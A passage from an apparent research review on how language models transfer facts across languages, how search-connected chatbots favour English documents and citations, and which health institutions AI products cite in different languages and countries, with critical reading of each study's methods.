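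The percentages also depend heavily on the questions. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B has a transfer score of 74.7 percent on *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a test about music, films and sport, compared with 23.5 percent on ECLeKTic. A language labelled "low-resource" in these tests may also be fairly well resourced. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 45.8 on ECLeKTic when facts had to cross between high-resource languages and 45.3 when they had to cross from a high-resource language to a low-resource one. The low-resource languages must come from the same list of 12, all of which have a substantial Wikipedia, so the small gap offers little reassurance about languages without one.

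Bajpai and colleagues suggest that tests without search have limited practical importance because search is easily available. But the audit of health citations showed that a model that can search doesn't always do so.

### Removing the facts from the training text

ECLeKTic is based on the assumption that if Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister only in German, a model probably learned about him in German, but no one can be sure that the model's training data didn't also include a French film magazine that mentioned him. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed this doubt by training their own models. They continued training a small English model on Persian text, using several versions of the text with particular facts taken out. They then tested the models on 500 facts, each with five similar answers to choose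 from, such as five Iranian cities for a poet's birthplace.

A model trained on the full Persian text correctly answered in Persian 59.7 percent of the facts it got right in English. When the team deleted only sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a poet and a city, the score fell to 48.9 percent. It probably stayed that high because the model could still piece the fact together from neighbouring sentences. When they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the poet, it fell to 39.9 percent. A model with no Persian training scored 27.5 percent, so some knowledge crossed from English, but not much. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference.

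The strictest version of the model transferred 41.5 percent of facts about globally famous subjects, but only 25.0 percent of facts about Persian ones. The median Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English training data, compared with about 196,000 times for the median famous subject. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English hardly transferred.

These models had 572 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, and Persian has far more text than Twi. Still, the result suggests that a model answering health questions in Twi could plausibly carry over the symptoms of depression from English, because they appear constantly in English text. It is much less likely to carry over which clinic in Kumasi treats depression, because few people have written about that in English.

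### Five Wikipedias and the answers to health questions

In *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (2025), Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues looked for traces of particular sources in health answers. They built a dataset, MultiWikiHealthCare, by finding popular health topics through Google Trends and collecting the matching Wikipedia articles in English, German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese. They compared the articles with InfoGap, which uses a language model to break each article into single facts and then searches for each fact in the other language's article. The paper's table covers 502 articles.

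| Edition | Facts found | Share of English facts also in this edition | Share of this edition's facts also in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 205,468 | – | – |
| German | 118,268 | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Italian | 96,342 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Turkish | 47,711 | 33.8% | 91.8% |
| Chinese | 6,155 | 7.0% | 59.5% |

English Wikipedia clearly has the most material, but the percentages should be read with caution. A third of the English facts would be about 69,000, more than the Turkish articles contain in total, so several English facts must be matched to the same Turkish one. The Chinese articles yielded only 728 paragraphs, fewer than two per article. That is so few for subjects such as diabetes that the software may have missed some text. Native speakers checked 50 matches per language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with them, InfoGap scored 0.84 for Turkish but only 0.64 for Italian,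 where random guessing scored 0.54.

The editions also differ in which authorities they rely on. All of them often cite two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the German edition also cites national sources, such as the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency.

Next, the team took facts that appeared in both English and one of the other languages, and used a language model to turn them into questions, such as when low blood sugar usually occurs. They asked three openly available models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Aya Expanse 32B) between 502 and 997 questions per language, once in the original language and once in English. To see which Wikipedia an answer resembled more, they used AlignScore, a smaller model that estimates, sentence by sentence, how well a reference passage supports a text. They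 report its scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

Llama's answers to the Turkish questions scored 27.4 against the Turkish passages and 30.9 against the English ones. Both scores are low because a chatbot's answer includes a lot of background that a short passage doesn't mention, so 27.4 does not mean that 27 percent of the answer was correct. The important comparison is between the two scores, and here the answers matched the English passages slightly better. All three models scored higher against the English passages in all four languages, though Llama's margin in German was less than half a point. When the team asked the same questions in English, Llama's scores dropped to 17.0 against the Turkish passages and 21.6 against the English ones.

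Schlicht and colleagues see this as evidence that the models favour English sources even when people ask in other languages. That may well be true, and it would fit what Lu and colleagues saw inside a model. But the scoring also favours English somewhat. AlignScore works in English, so the team had to translate the answers and the Turkish passages, while the English passages kept their original wording. And when a question had several matching English passages, the team kept only the highest score, which gave English more chances to score well. Both could have contributed to the 3.5-point lead.

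The test also can't show what happens to advice that exists only in Turkish, because every question came from a fact that both editions contained. Alignment doesn't mean an answer is clinically correct, either. Nobody checked the passages or the answers against medical evidence, so an answer that repeated a mistake in Turkish Wikipedia would score well.

The team found little sign that longer, more detailed Wikipedia articles go with better answers, as one might also expect if Wikipedia shaped the answers directly. Correlations between the size of an article (its sections, paragraphs and facts) and the quality or length of the answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlations were for Chinese. Models are trained on much more than Wikipedia, so the gaps between its language editions can't by themselves explain the gaps between answers.

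The team also tried to bring the answers closer to the local source. They asked the questions in English and added the relevant Turkish passage, translated into English, to the prompt. Llama's alignment with Turkish Wikipedia rose from 17.3 to 78.7. A rise was to be expected, because they scored the answers against the same passage they had supplied. Alignment with English Wikipedia also rose, from 22.5 to 59.2, because the two passages shared a fact. The experiment does show that a model will follow a local source if the right passage is in its prompt, which is also how an approved collection is supposed to work.

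Fetching documents automatically had a different effect. The team searched PubMed, a large medical research index, for a topic together with a nationality, such as "allergy" and "Turkish", and gave the model the ten articles that best matched each question. Adding "Turkish" to the search did not produce a Turkish point of view, as Llama's alignment with Turkish Wikipedia rose only to 23.5, while its alignment with English Wikipedia rose to 33.7. The articles were often noisy, and some left the models unsure what to answer. This small test suggests that retrieval can strengthen the influence of English on answers, though how search products choose among documents in several languages is a separate problem.

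### When to ask in the local language

If so much of a model's knowledge is easiest to reach through English, a Nepali speaker might get better answers by translating a question into English first. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Masked Advantage* with about 80 models and 13 languages, including Nepali, Telugu, Hindi, Arabic and French. The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, both in the local language and in English. One set needed no local knowledge, and the other covered the history, law or customs of a place where people speak the language.

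The results give two measures, each of which subtracts a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. *GlobalGap* does this for the general questions and *LocalGap* for the cultural ones. A negative number means that English works better. Zhang and colleagues estimate ability with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*)),

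where θ is ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. This lets them compare two sets of questions that are not equally hard.

GlobalGap, which covers general questions, was negative for every language and model in the main comparison. It averaged −1.22 for Nepali and Telugu, the languages with the fewest resources. A gap that size would lower a model's chance of answering a general question correctly from 50 percent in English to about 23 percent in Nepali or Telugu. LocalGap, which covers cultural questions, showed a much smaller loss for the same two languages, averaging −0.27, which would lower a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent. It was positive for Chinese and French, so asking about local matters in the local language gave better results.

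Zhang and colleagues treat GlobalGap as a measure of how well a model handles the language, and subtract it from LocalGap to isolate access to local knowledge. They call the result *KnowledgeGap*. For Nepali and Telugu, LocalGap is −0.27 and GlobalGap is −1.22, so KnowledgeGap is +0.95. It was positive in 98 percent of cases. They conclude that local knowledge is usually easier to reach through the local language, but that a model's weak command of the language hides this advantage.

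The subtraction may exaggerate the gap, however. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local languages and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. Awkward translation would lower scores in the local language on the general questions and in English on the cultural ones, and both effects make KnowledgeGap larger. Native speakers threw out poor translations of the cultural questions, which should help, but a fairer comparison would also include general questions originally written in Nepali or Telugu.

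LocalGap needs no such subtraction and is the better guide for choosing which language to type in. English is the better choice for general facts with nearly all of these models, but for local facts the choice depends on the model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the local language on most cultural questions. So did models from the region. Two from the United Arab Emirates averaged +0.82 in Arabic, while the other models averaged −0.12. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also had positive gaps in those languages.

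None of the 13 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and multiple-choice questions may miss problems that appear when a model has to write the answer itself. A Twi speaker who knows English well would probably get a better answer about the symptoms of depression by asking in English. For the clinic in Kumasi, asking in either language is unlikely to help unless the model's training text included information about it.

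## How search-connected systems choose among documents in different languages

A system that searches the web can identify a clinic in Kumasi that treats depression without having learned about it in training, as long as it finds a page with that information and uses it. Language can affect the choice of pages at four points: when the system writes search queries, when search software matches and ranks documents, when the model composes an answer, and when it attaches citations.

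*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it sent an average of three queries per message, received 43 links and cited about 13 percent of them. The products also drew on different sources. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but never appeared in Claude's. The study focuses on English and does not measure how these systems select pages in other languages.

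### Writing the search queries

Models' search queries are almost always under 15 words, and later queries often reuse words from pages that earlier queries found. An early search in English could therefore lead to more English searches, although Amani and colleagues did not test this.

Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, analyzed more than 10 million ChatGPT prompts and 20 million background searches. The firm kept only prompts whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish from Poland. Rudzki reports in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* that ChatGPT ran 43 percent of its background searches for non-English prompts in English, and that about 78 percent of these prompts led to at least one English search. That second share ranged from 66 percent for Spanish to 94 percent for Turkish. According to Peec AI's documentation, the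 study dates from February 2026.

The figures are less reliable than their scale suggests. Rudzki also writes that every non-English session included an English search, which contradicts the 78 percent. He does not explain how the firm identified the language of a query, which is hard when the query is mostly brand names. His examples concern shopping, companies and political parties, not health. One of them shows how a background search can change the question. When a user asked in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands, ChatGPT searched once in English and once in Spanish, and it added the word "global" to the Spanish query.

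Search Engine Land's *Should multilingual websites add English pages for AI visibility?* presents an analysis of multilingual websites by the marketing agency OMcollective. The agency found that the preference for English pages may be peculiar to ChatGPT. For Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI products, it divided English pages' share of AI citations by their share of appearances in ordinary search results, so a value above 1 means that a product favours English more than ordinary search does. Copilot scored 1.07 and Google's products 0.79. For ChatGPT, the agency had only server logs, so it used visits from Google's crawler as the baseline. The program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's answers took English pages about 2.6 times as often as that baseline would predict. The ChatGPT data came from 26 sites, and parts of the analysis used fewer than ten, so the contrast between ChatGPT and the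 other products is more reliable than the exact numbers.

*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the language of every query that ten AI models wrote while working on 200 research puzzles, each requiring clues in at least two languages. To identify the town of Čelinac, for example, a model had to find a church whose name was only in French in the researchers' database and a person whose name was only in Serbian. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7 percent of the puzzles.

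Staying in the language of the question or getting stuck in English accounted for only 5.8 percent of the errors that the team could classify. In another 22.2 percent, the model switched to an unhelpful language, and in 37.8 percent it used some but not all of the necessary languages. Strong models can therefore look beyond English when a task requires it. But the models had up to 1,000 steps and six hours per puzzle, and the team had deliberately chosen clues without English names. These results can't be used to estimate how often a consumer chatbot searches in English when someone asks an ordinary question in Turkish, let alone Twi.

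Searching in English does no harm if English pages hold the answer. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *MARCA*, gave 14 models the same 52 research questions in English and Portuguese and found small, mixed differences. With basic search tools, GPT-5.2 met 83.7 percent of the requirements in English and 85.5 percent in Portuguese, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8 to 73.3 percent. The team suspects that some models translate Portuguese questions into English before searching, but did not inspect the queries to check. Translating would work for a question about Golden Globe winners but not for one about who holds Brazilian government posts.

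English documents may be almost useless for answering questions that come from local sources. *MSQA* (2026) includes 913 non-English factual questions, taken from sources in each language. A search found direct English evidence for only 43 of them, or 4.7 percent. The search was not exhaustive, so the true figure may be higher.

### Matching and ranking documents

The older search method scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. BM25 is the standard version. An English query shares few words with a Swahili page, so the page scores close to zero however relevant it is. Dense retrieval instead uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers, even in different languages, and the software returns the closest matches. The quality of those matches depends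 on how well the network has learned the languages.

*Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the rankings that the same query produces in different languages. A system without language bias would put the same documents in the same order each time. BM25's rankings varied more across languages than those of mDPR, a dense system, and rankings were generally more consistent for languages with more resources.

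The effect on answers can be severe. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 830 difficult English questions with a fixed document collection and used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents into 11 languages. AI agents had to search the collection and answer in English. In a second test, the team gave each agent all the supporting documents instead of having it search. The results below are for one agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the best dense retriever in the study.

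| Language of the supporting documents | Correct after searching (%) | Correct when given the documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9 | 92.9 |
| French | 26.1 | 97.1 |
| Swahili | 17.4 | 89.9 |
| Wolof | 14.5 | 87.0 |
| Yoruba | 7.2 | 94.2 |
| Zulu | 4.3 | 78.3 |
| Japanese | 4.3 | 73.9 |

The agent answered 5 of 69 questions correctly when it had to find the Yoruba documents itself and 65 when it was given them. It could evidently read Yoruba well enough, so search was the main obstacle. Zulu and Japanese documents were also harder for the agent to use once it had them. Japanese has far more online text than Zulu, so the amount of online text can't fully explain these difficulties.

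Each language had a different set of about 70 questions, and the team ran each test once, so small differences between rows mean little. The questions were also all in English. A system that searches in Yoruba has the opposite problem, because it can match Yoruba pages easily but may not match English ones as easily. The test pages were translations of existing English pages, but much of the difficulty with Yoruba health information is that nobody has written it.

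### Composing the answer and attaching citations

When a search returns documents in several languages, a model may show a *language preference*, which is a tendency to use or cite documents in one language over equally relevant ones in another. Counting citations isn't enough to detect this preference, because the English pages in the results may be better.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, got around this by showing models the same document in different languages. They started with 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like how fingerprint unlock works on phones. Each question came with a few relevant English documents, which the team translated into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili using Google Translate. OpenAI's o3 model then used the English documents to write a short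 answer to each question, with numbered citations.

The team kept a sentence only if it had one citation, at least two of three other models picked the cited document as the best support, and a separate program found that the document supported the sentence. This left 792 sentences.

Six openly available models then took the test. Each saw the question, the documents and one of the sentences, ending in an open square bracket, and the team checked whether the model's most likely next word was the number of the correct document. They repeated this with the correct document in each language while leaving all the others in English. The citation accuracy gap for a language ℓ is

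Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English),

where Acc is the percentage of sentences for which the model picked the right document. For Aya 23 8B with Swahili, this is 22.4 − 60.0 = −37.6 points. In other words, the model cited the right document for about 475 of the 792 sentences when it was in English, but for only about 177 when the same document was in Swahili. For Gemma 3 27B the gap is 74.0 − 86.2 = −12.2 points.

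| Model | English (%) | French (%) | Swahili (%) | Swahili gap (points) | Developer lists Swahili as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.9 | 53.0 | −14.4 | No |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 | −32.2 | Yes |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 48.5 | 22.4 | −37.6 | No |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0 | 76.0 | 54.7 | −28.3 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 79.0 | 74.0 | −12.2 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 77.4 | 67.3 | −18.6 | No |

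Every model did best with English in all eight comparisons. The average gap from English was about 8 points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The gap was largest when the correct document was in the middle of the list, where models already tend to overlook information.

When the team translated the questions and had o3 write new answers in the same languages, however, the models tended to favour documents in the language of the question. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the others were in English. A model answering in Swahili might therefore favour a Swahili page, provided the search has found it.

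The last experiment tested whether a document's language could outweigh its relevance. It used 231 English questions about Wikipedia passages, each with one relevant passage and one on a related topic that didn't answer the question. Compared with when both passages were in English, models cited the relevant passage less often when only that passage was in another language, and more often when only the irrelevant one was. Ki and colleagues conclude that models sometimes cite an irrelevant English document over a relevant one in another language.

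### Preference or poor reading?

The scores could reflect either a preference for English or difficulty matching an English sentence with a Swahili document. "Preference" implies that the model understands both versions of a document and chooses the English one. The test with irrelevant passages doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that reads Swahili badly will both miss relevant Swahili passages and easily ignore irrelevant ones.

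Ki and colleagues have fairly good evidence that bad machine translation, the simplest explanation, is not the main cause of the English advantage. When they estimated translation quality with software, Bengali documents scored better than Arabic ones, yet the average gap was much larger for Bengali. The English advantage also remained when they used a different translation system.

However, a good translation doesn't help a model that can't read the language. Aya's developer lists neither Swahili nor Bengali among its languages, and Aya's gaps were by far the largest in those two. Official support doesn't guarantee that a model reads a language well either, as Qwen 3 8B's results with Swahili suggest. A subtler problem with the design is that o3 wrote its sentences from the English documents, so a sentence may share names and phrases with the English version that disappear in translation.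 The team compared how closely the questions resembled the documents in each language and found almost no difference, but that comparison left out the sentences that the models had to match.

A cleaner test would first check that a model can answer a question from the Swahili document alone, then measure citations only for the documents it has understood. If the model still cited English documents more often, "preference" would be the right word. Without such a test, the results are best read as an English advantage with more than one possible cause. The publisher of a Swahili health page loses the citation whatever the cause, but the cause matters more to developers, because teaching a model to read Swahili better would not remove a preference for English.

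Citations also don't show everything that goes into an answer. In tests by Amani and colleagues, between 14 and 53 percent of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. A page in Swahili or English could therefore shape an answer without being cited.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

The controlled experiments isolate single steps, whereas Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested all the steps together in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services in their own languages, so the articles are not translations from English. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into multiple-choice questions about specific details, 2,100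 in all. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI then answered the questions with web search on.

Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent in the other five languages. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The team attributes this mainly to search, since the models wrote fluently and reasoned competently in Hindi. Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The chatbot had failed to find relevant material in 38.8 percent of them and had found a different source on the same subject, with different details, in 32.7 percent, so retrieval problems made up 71.5 percent in total. Misreading the correct source accounted for 3.3 percent.

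One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent. The chatbots answered from English maritime sources that gave 10 to 12 percent. This counts as an error because the answer key came from the BBC article, but the English figure may have been reasonable for a different period or definition. A reader in Delhi would have received an answer with a credible source and no hint that the Hindi report gave a different figure.

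For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, but it still received only 3.1 percent of citations, compared with 2.2 percent for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language site. Wikipedia is also a single site, whereas Hindi journalism is spread over many. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar result outside news, with Wikipedia ranking first in 11 of the 12 languages used for questions about companies.

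Part of the Hindi gap arises because BBC Hindi had more stories about local events, transport and education, on which the chatbots scored lower in every language. Hindi accuracy was still lower when the team compared questions on the same topic. The BBC also restricts AI companies' crawlers, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it, so they usually had to find the facts elsewhere. The scores overstate the accuracy of all the systems because the questions came with answer options. On one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

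According to Peec's figures, ChatGPT adds English searches to Turkish prompts more often than to prompts in any other language, but Turkish accuracy in the BBC test was within about two points of English. The two sets of questions have little in common, but together the results suggest that English searches don't necessarily make answers worse when there is also plenty of well-indexed material in the asker's language. Hindi also has a lot of text compared with under-resourced languages. The BBC test included none of those languages, so it can't provide an error rate for Hausa or Tigrinya.

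### Separating the language from the place

Two studies varied the language of the question independently of the user's location. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries and sent them to three search engines and four language models with web search. They posed as four kinds of user: a local asking in the country's language, a tourist there asking in English, a member of the diaspora in the United States asking in the country's language, and a foreigner in the United States asking in English.

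For local users, 41.3 percent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for all four language models, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 for Perplexity. For the other kinds of user, the models sometimes returned more domestic news than the search engines and sometimes less. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than half. Much of the shortage of local news therefore exists in ordinary web search, and the language models add to it.

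"Domestic" here refers to the outlet's country, not its language, so an Argentine newspaper counts as foreign in Peru. The models tested were old, from 2024 and 2025. For Haiti, the team asked questions in French rather than Haitian Creole, which nearly everyone there speaks, so the study provides no evidence about the less-resourced of the two languages.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, found that the language of a question and the user's location affect the recommendations in different ways. He asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, six times for each combination of language and connection location. From Istanbul, ChatGPT named Turkish companies every time he asked in Turkish and never when he asked in English. When he asked in Turkish from Berlin, it answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German companies. From Tallinn,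 an Estonian company appeared in all six runs in Estonian, four in Russian and none in English.

In two of the English runs from Tallinn, ChatGPT noted that the user was in Estonia and that local tax rules favoured a local product, but recommended only foreign ones. The effect disappeared for project-management software, where no domestic company appeared in any language. Żatuchin suspects that national regulation explains the difference, since accounting software has to follow local tax law.

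If the chatbot recommends health services the way it recommends accounting software, the Twi speaker in London would get British services described in Twi when she asks in Twi, and might get American ones when she asks in English. This is a guess based on a small experiment on commercial products. Żatuchin also works for a company in the AI-visibility business, and the chatbot's answers included no citations he could inspect, so the recommendations could have come from either its training data or search.

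### What improves the choice

Models answer well when given the right local passage, as the experiment with Turkish Wikipedia showed, but the system has to find that passage first. Better retrieval software has produced the largest measured gain. In tests by Lu, Zeng and colleagues, when the supporting documents were not in the language of the question, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 17.5 percent of questions correctly with BM25 and 42.3 percent with the best dense retriever. When the documents were in English, it answered 64.7 percent correctly.

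Changes to the queries helped less. When the same team added a smaller model's reasoning notes to each query to give the retriever more context, accuracy on the translated documents rose from 11.9 to 14.6 percent. Letting the model think and search for longer raised accuracy to 15.2 percent, but this took nearly 29 searches per question, while the model had reached the same accuracy with English documents in two searches.

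When Zeng and colleagues wrote their puzzles in a language that one of the clues required, average accuracy improved only slightly. Models were much less likely to stop before reaching all the necessary languages, but about twice as likely to search in a wrong one. *MARS* (2026) instructs its agent to choose which language editions of Wikipedia to search, and the agent translates or respells names to suit each one. A name in Latin letters will not match the same name in Ge'ez script, so this would help with searches in Tigrinya, but only if the relevant article exists.

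Another approach changes the ranking itself. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* introduces LaKDA, which penalises dense retrievers during training when the same query gets different results in different languages. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The method made mDPR's rankings more consistent across languages, but consistent rankings can still be unbalanced. A system that gave everyone the same ten American pages would be perfectly consistent, but those pages would not help people in other countries find the nearest clinic.

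Developers could instead reserve some places in the results for domestic or local-language pages. Kerche and colleagues suggest that companies could give domestic news more visibility, but they did not test this. For health topics, such a rule would need a quality check, because promoting pages like the popular Amharic and Tigrinya videos about miracle fruit would do harm.

Publishers can also adapt to the bias by adding English versions of their pages. In the OMcollective analysis, sites with an English section received 892 Copilot citations for every 10,000 appearances in search results, compared with 585 for sites without one. The two groups of sites may differ in other ways, so the English pages may not explain the whole gap. English pages also need to be kept up to date. One bank updated its rates in Dutch and French but left an old English PDF online, and an AI assistant quoted the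 PDF to customers. If a health ministry translates its guidance into English but doesn't update the translation, a chatbot could give patients an outdated dose.

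## Which health institutions AI products cite

Two 2026 audits recorded which sources AI products cite when asked about health. Nguyen and colleagues tested three products on mental health questions in seven languages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) covered a wider range of health topics in 12 countries. It used Google and Baidu, the leading search engine in China, where the government blocks Google.

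Both audits report a *local citation share*, the proportion of cited sources that come from the asker's country or are in the asker's language. They define "local" differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Mental health questions in seven languages

Nguyen and colleagues wrote 20 English questions about topics such as symptoms, medication and crisis help. In June and July 2026, seven annotators entered them into the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. They asked each question ten times per product, adding "List your sources" in half the attempts.

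Native speakers translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi. These were about how depression is diagnosed, what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information are most trustworthy. The responses, 600 in English and 90 in each other language, contained 15,942 citations in total.

A program then sorted the cited sites into nine types. The table gives each type's share of the English citations, in percent.

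| Source type | All three products | ChatGPT | Google AI Overview | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 22.6 | 26.4 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Commercial health, such as WebMD | 22.6 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Academic and journals | 21.6 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Charities and advocacy groups | 13.3 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Nonprofit hospitals, such as Mayo Clinic | 11.6 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
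| Encyclopedias | 3.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Social media and video | 3.0 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| News | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Other | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ten sites supplied 43.6 percent of the English citations. The United States government runs four of them: the PubMed family of research databases, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and MedlinePlus. The only other national health authority in the ten is Britain's National Health Service. The annotators were in the United States, which may have favoured the American sites.

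The mix of sources also depended on the topic of the question. Commercial sites supplied a third of the citations in answers about medication, and charities and advocacy groups supplied 41.6 percent of those in answers about crisis help.

Much of the commercial share seems to come from the consumer products rather than the models behind them. The commercial share of English citations fell to 12.2 percent in the team's side experiment, which didn't use the consumer products. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini took 70.6 percent of its citations from government sites and none from commercial ones. But the companies don't disclose which models run their free products, so some of the difference may be due to comparing different models.

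On the three questions that the team asked in every language, responses averaged 12.3 citations in English and 7.1 in Twi, the lowest average of any language. ChatGPT accounts for most of that gap, averaging 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi. Ten of its 30 Twi responses had no sources, and the other 20 averaged about 6.4.

The true rate of Twi answers without sources may be higher. Annotators were told to repeat a question up to five times if no sources appeared, so some answers without sources may not have been counted.

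These failures weren't limited to under-resourced languages. ChatGPT gave no sources in 23 percent of its Japanese responses, and Google gave none in 30 percent of its Hindi responses. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, probably because it is designed to show a fixed number.

A high count doesn't guarantee useful sources, either. One answer to the Hindi question about diagnosing depression cited a page selling Broadway tickets for *Hamilton*, apparently because doctors use a questionnaire called the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale.

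### What makes a citation local

The stricter of the team's two measures counts only national domains such as .jp as local. By that measure, the local share was 38.0 percent for the high-resource languages (Japanese and Spanish), 20.8 percent for the middle tier (Ukrainian and Hindi) and 3.3 percent for the low-resource languages (Nepali and Twi). The table adds the broader measure, which also counts sites whose web address indicates the language.

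| Language | National domains only (%) | National domains or a language sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Hindi | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Nepali | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Twi | 2.5 | 37.6 |

The average for high-resource languages combines very different results for Japanese and Spanish. Japan has many medical institutions that publish online in Japanese, whereas answers in Spanish relied heavily on translated pages from the United States government. Answers in Ukrainian often cited pages that foreign governments produced for refugees. The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor predictor of which countries' institutions AI products will cite.

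The 90 Twi responses contained about 640 citations, of which only about 16 were to a national domain. About 224 more were to other domains but had addresses that suggested a Twi page, for example by including a language code or setting. These 224 citations account for the whole difference between the two measures.

The products seem to find some Twi pages, but the team classified the addresses without reading the pages, and the paper doesn't name the publishers. A page on a .org site could be a Ghanaian charity's work or a foreign organisation's unchecked machine translation. The 224 citations may also point to only a few pages. The two-letter code for Twi, "tw", is also the country code for Taiwan, so a careless rule could mistake Taiwanese pages for Twi ones, and the paper doesn't mention a check for this.

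A count of national domains can also miss local institutions. Imagine that someone in Kumasi asks a question in Twi and gets these four citations:

| Cited page | National domains only | National domains or a language sign |
|---|---|---|
| A Ghanaian ministry's English page on a .gh site | Local | Local |
| A Ghanaian hospital's English page on a .org site | Not local | Not local |
| A Ghanaian doctor's English video on YouTube | Not local | Not local |
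| A British hospital's Twi leaflet, with a language code in its address | Not local | Local |

The local share is 25 percent by the first measure and 50 percent by the second, but 75 percent if someone looks up the publishers, because three of the four are Ghanaian. Neither automatic measure identifies the one page in Twi. A fair audit would have to record the publisher's country and the page's language separately, which would require someone to open the pages.

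Even when an answer cites a local page, that page may have had little influence on it. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for about 3,600 English health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the cited statements the researchers could check.

Overviews without citations also scored about as well as those with them when a model graded their accuracy and completeness against physicians' criteria, possibly because the model that writes the overviews sometimes works from its training data and adds sources afterwards. If so, an overview could cite a Japanese page for advice that the model learned from American text.

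### The same questions from different countries

Zha and Chang used Google Trends to find the ten most popular searches on each of 12 topics, including diabetes, depression, abortion and acupuncture. In May 2026, they ran these 120 searches in English on Google with the location set to each of 11 countries. They then repeated the searches in another language for four of those countries and in Chinese on Baidu, for a total of 1,920. They counted a source as local if its address had the country code of the place where the search appeared to come from.

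| Country | Local share, English (%) | Local share, other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2 | – |
| United Kingdom | 41.3 | – |
| United States | 33.7 | – |
| Canada | 27.7 | – |
| Japan | 16.6 | 57.5 |
| Singapore | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Norway | 8.5 | – |
| Malaysia | 4.6 | 42.1 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 36.4 |
| India | 2.3 | – |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | – |

The searches produced about six citations each on average, so if the Nigerian searches were typical, the Nigerian figure of 0.2 percent is one or two citations out of roughly 750.

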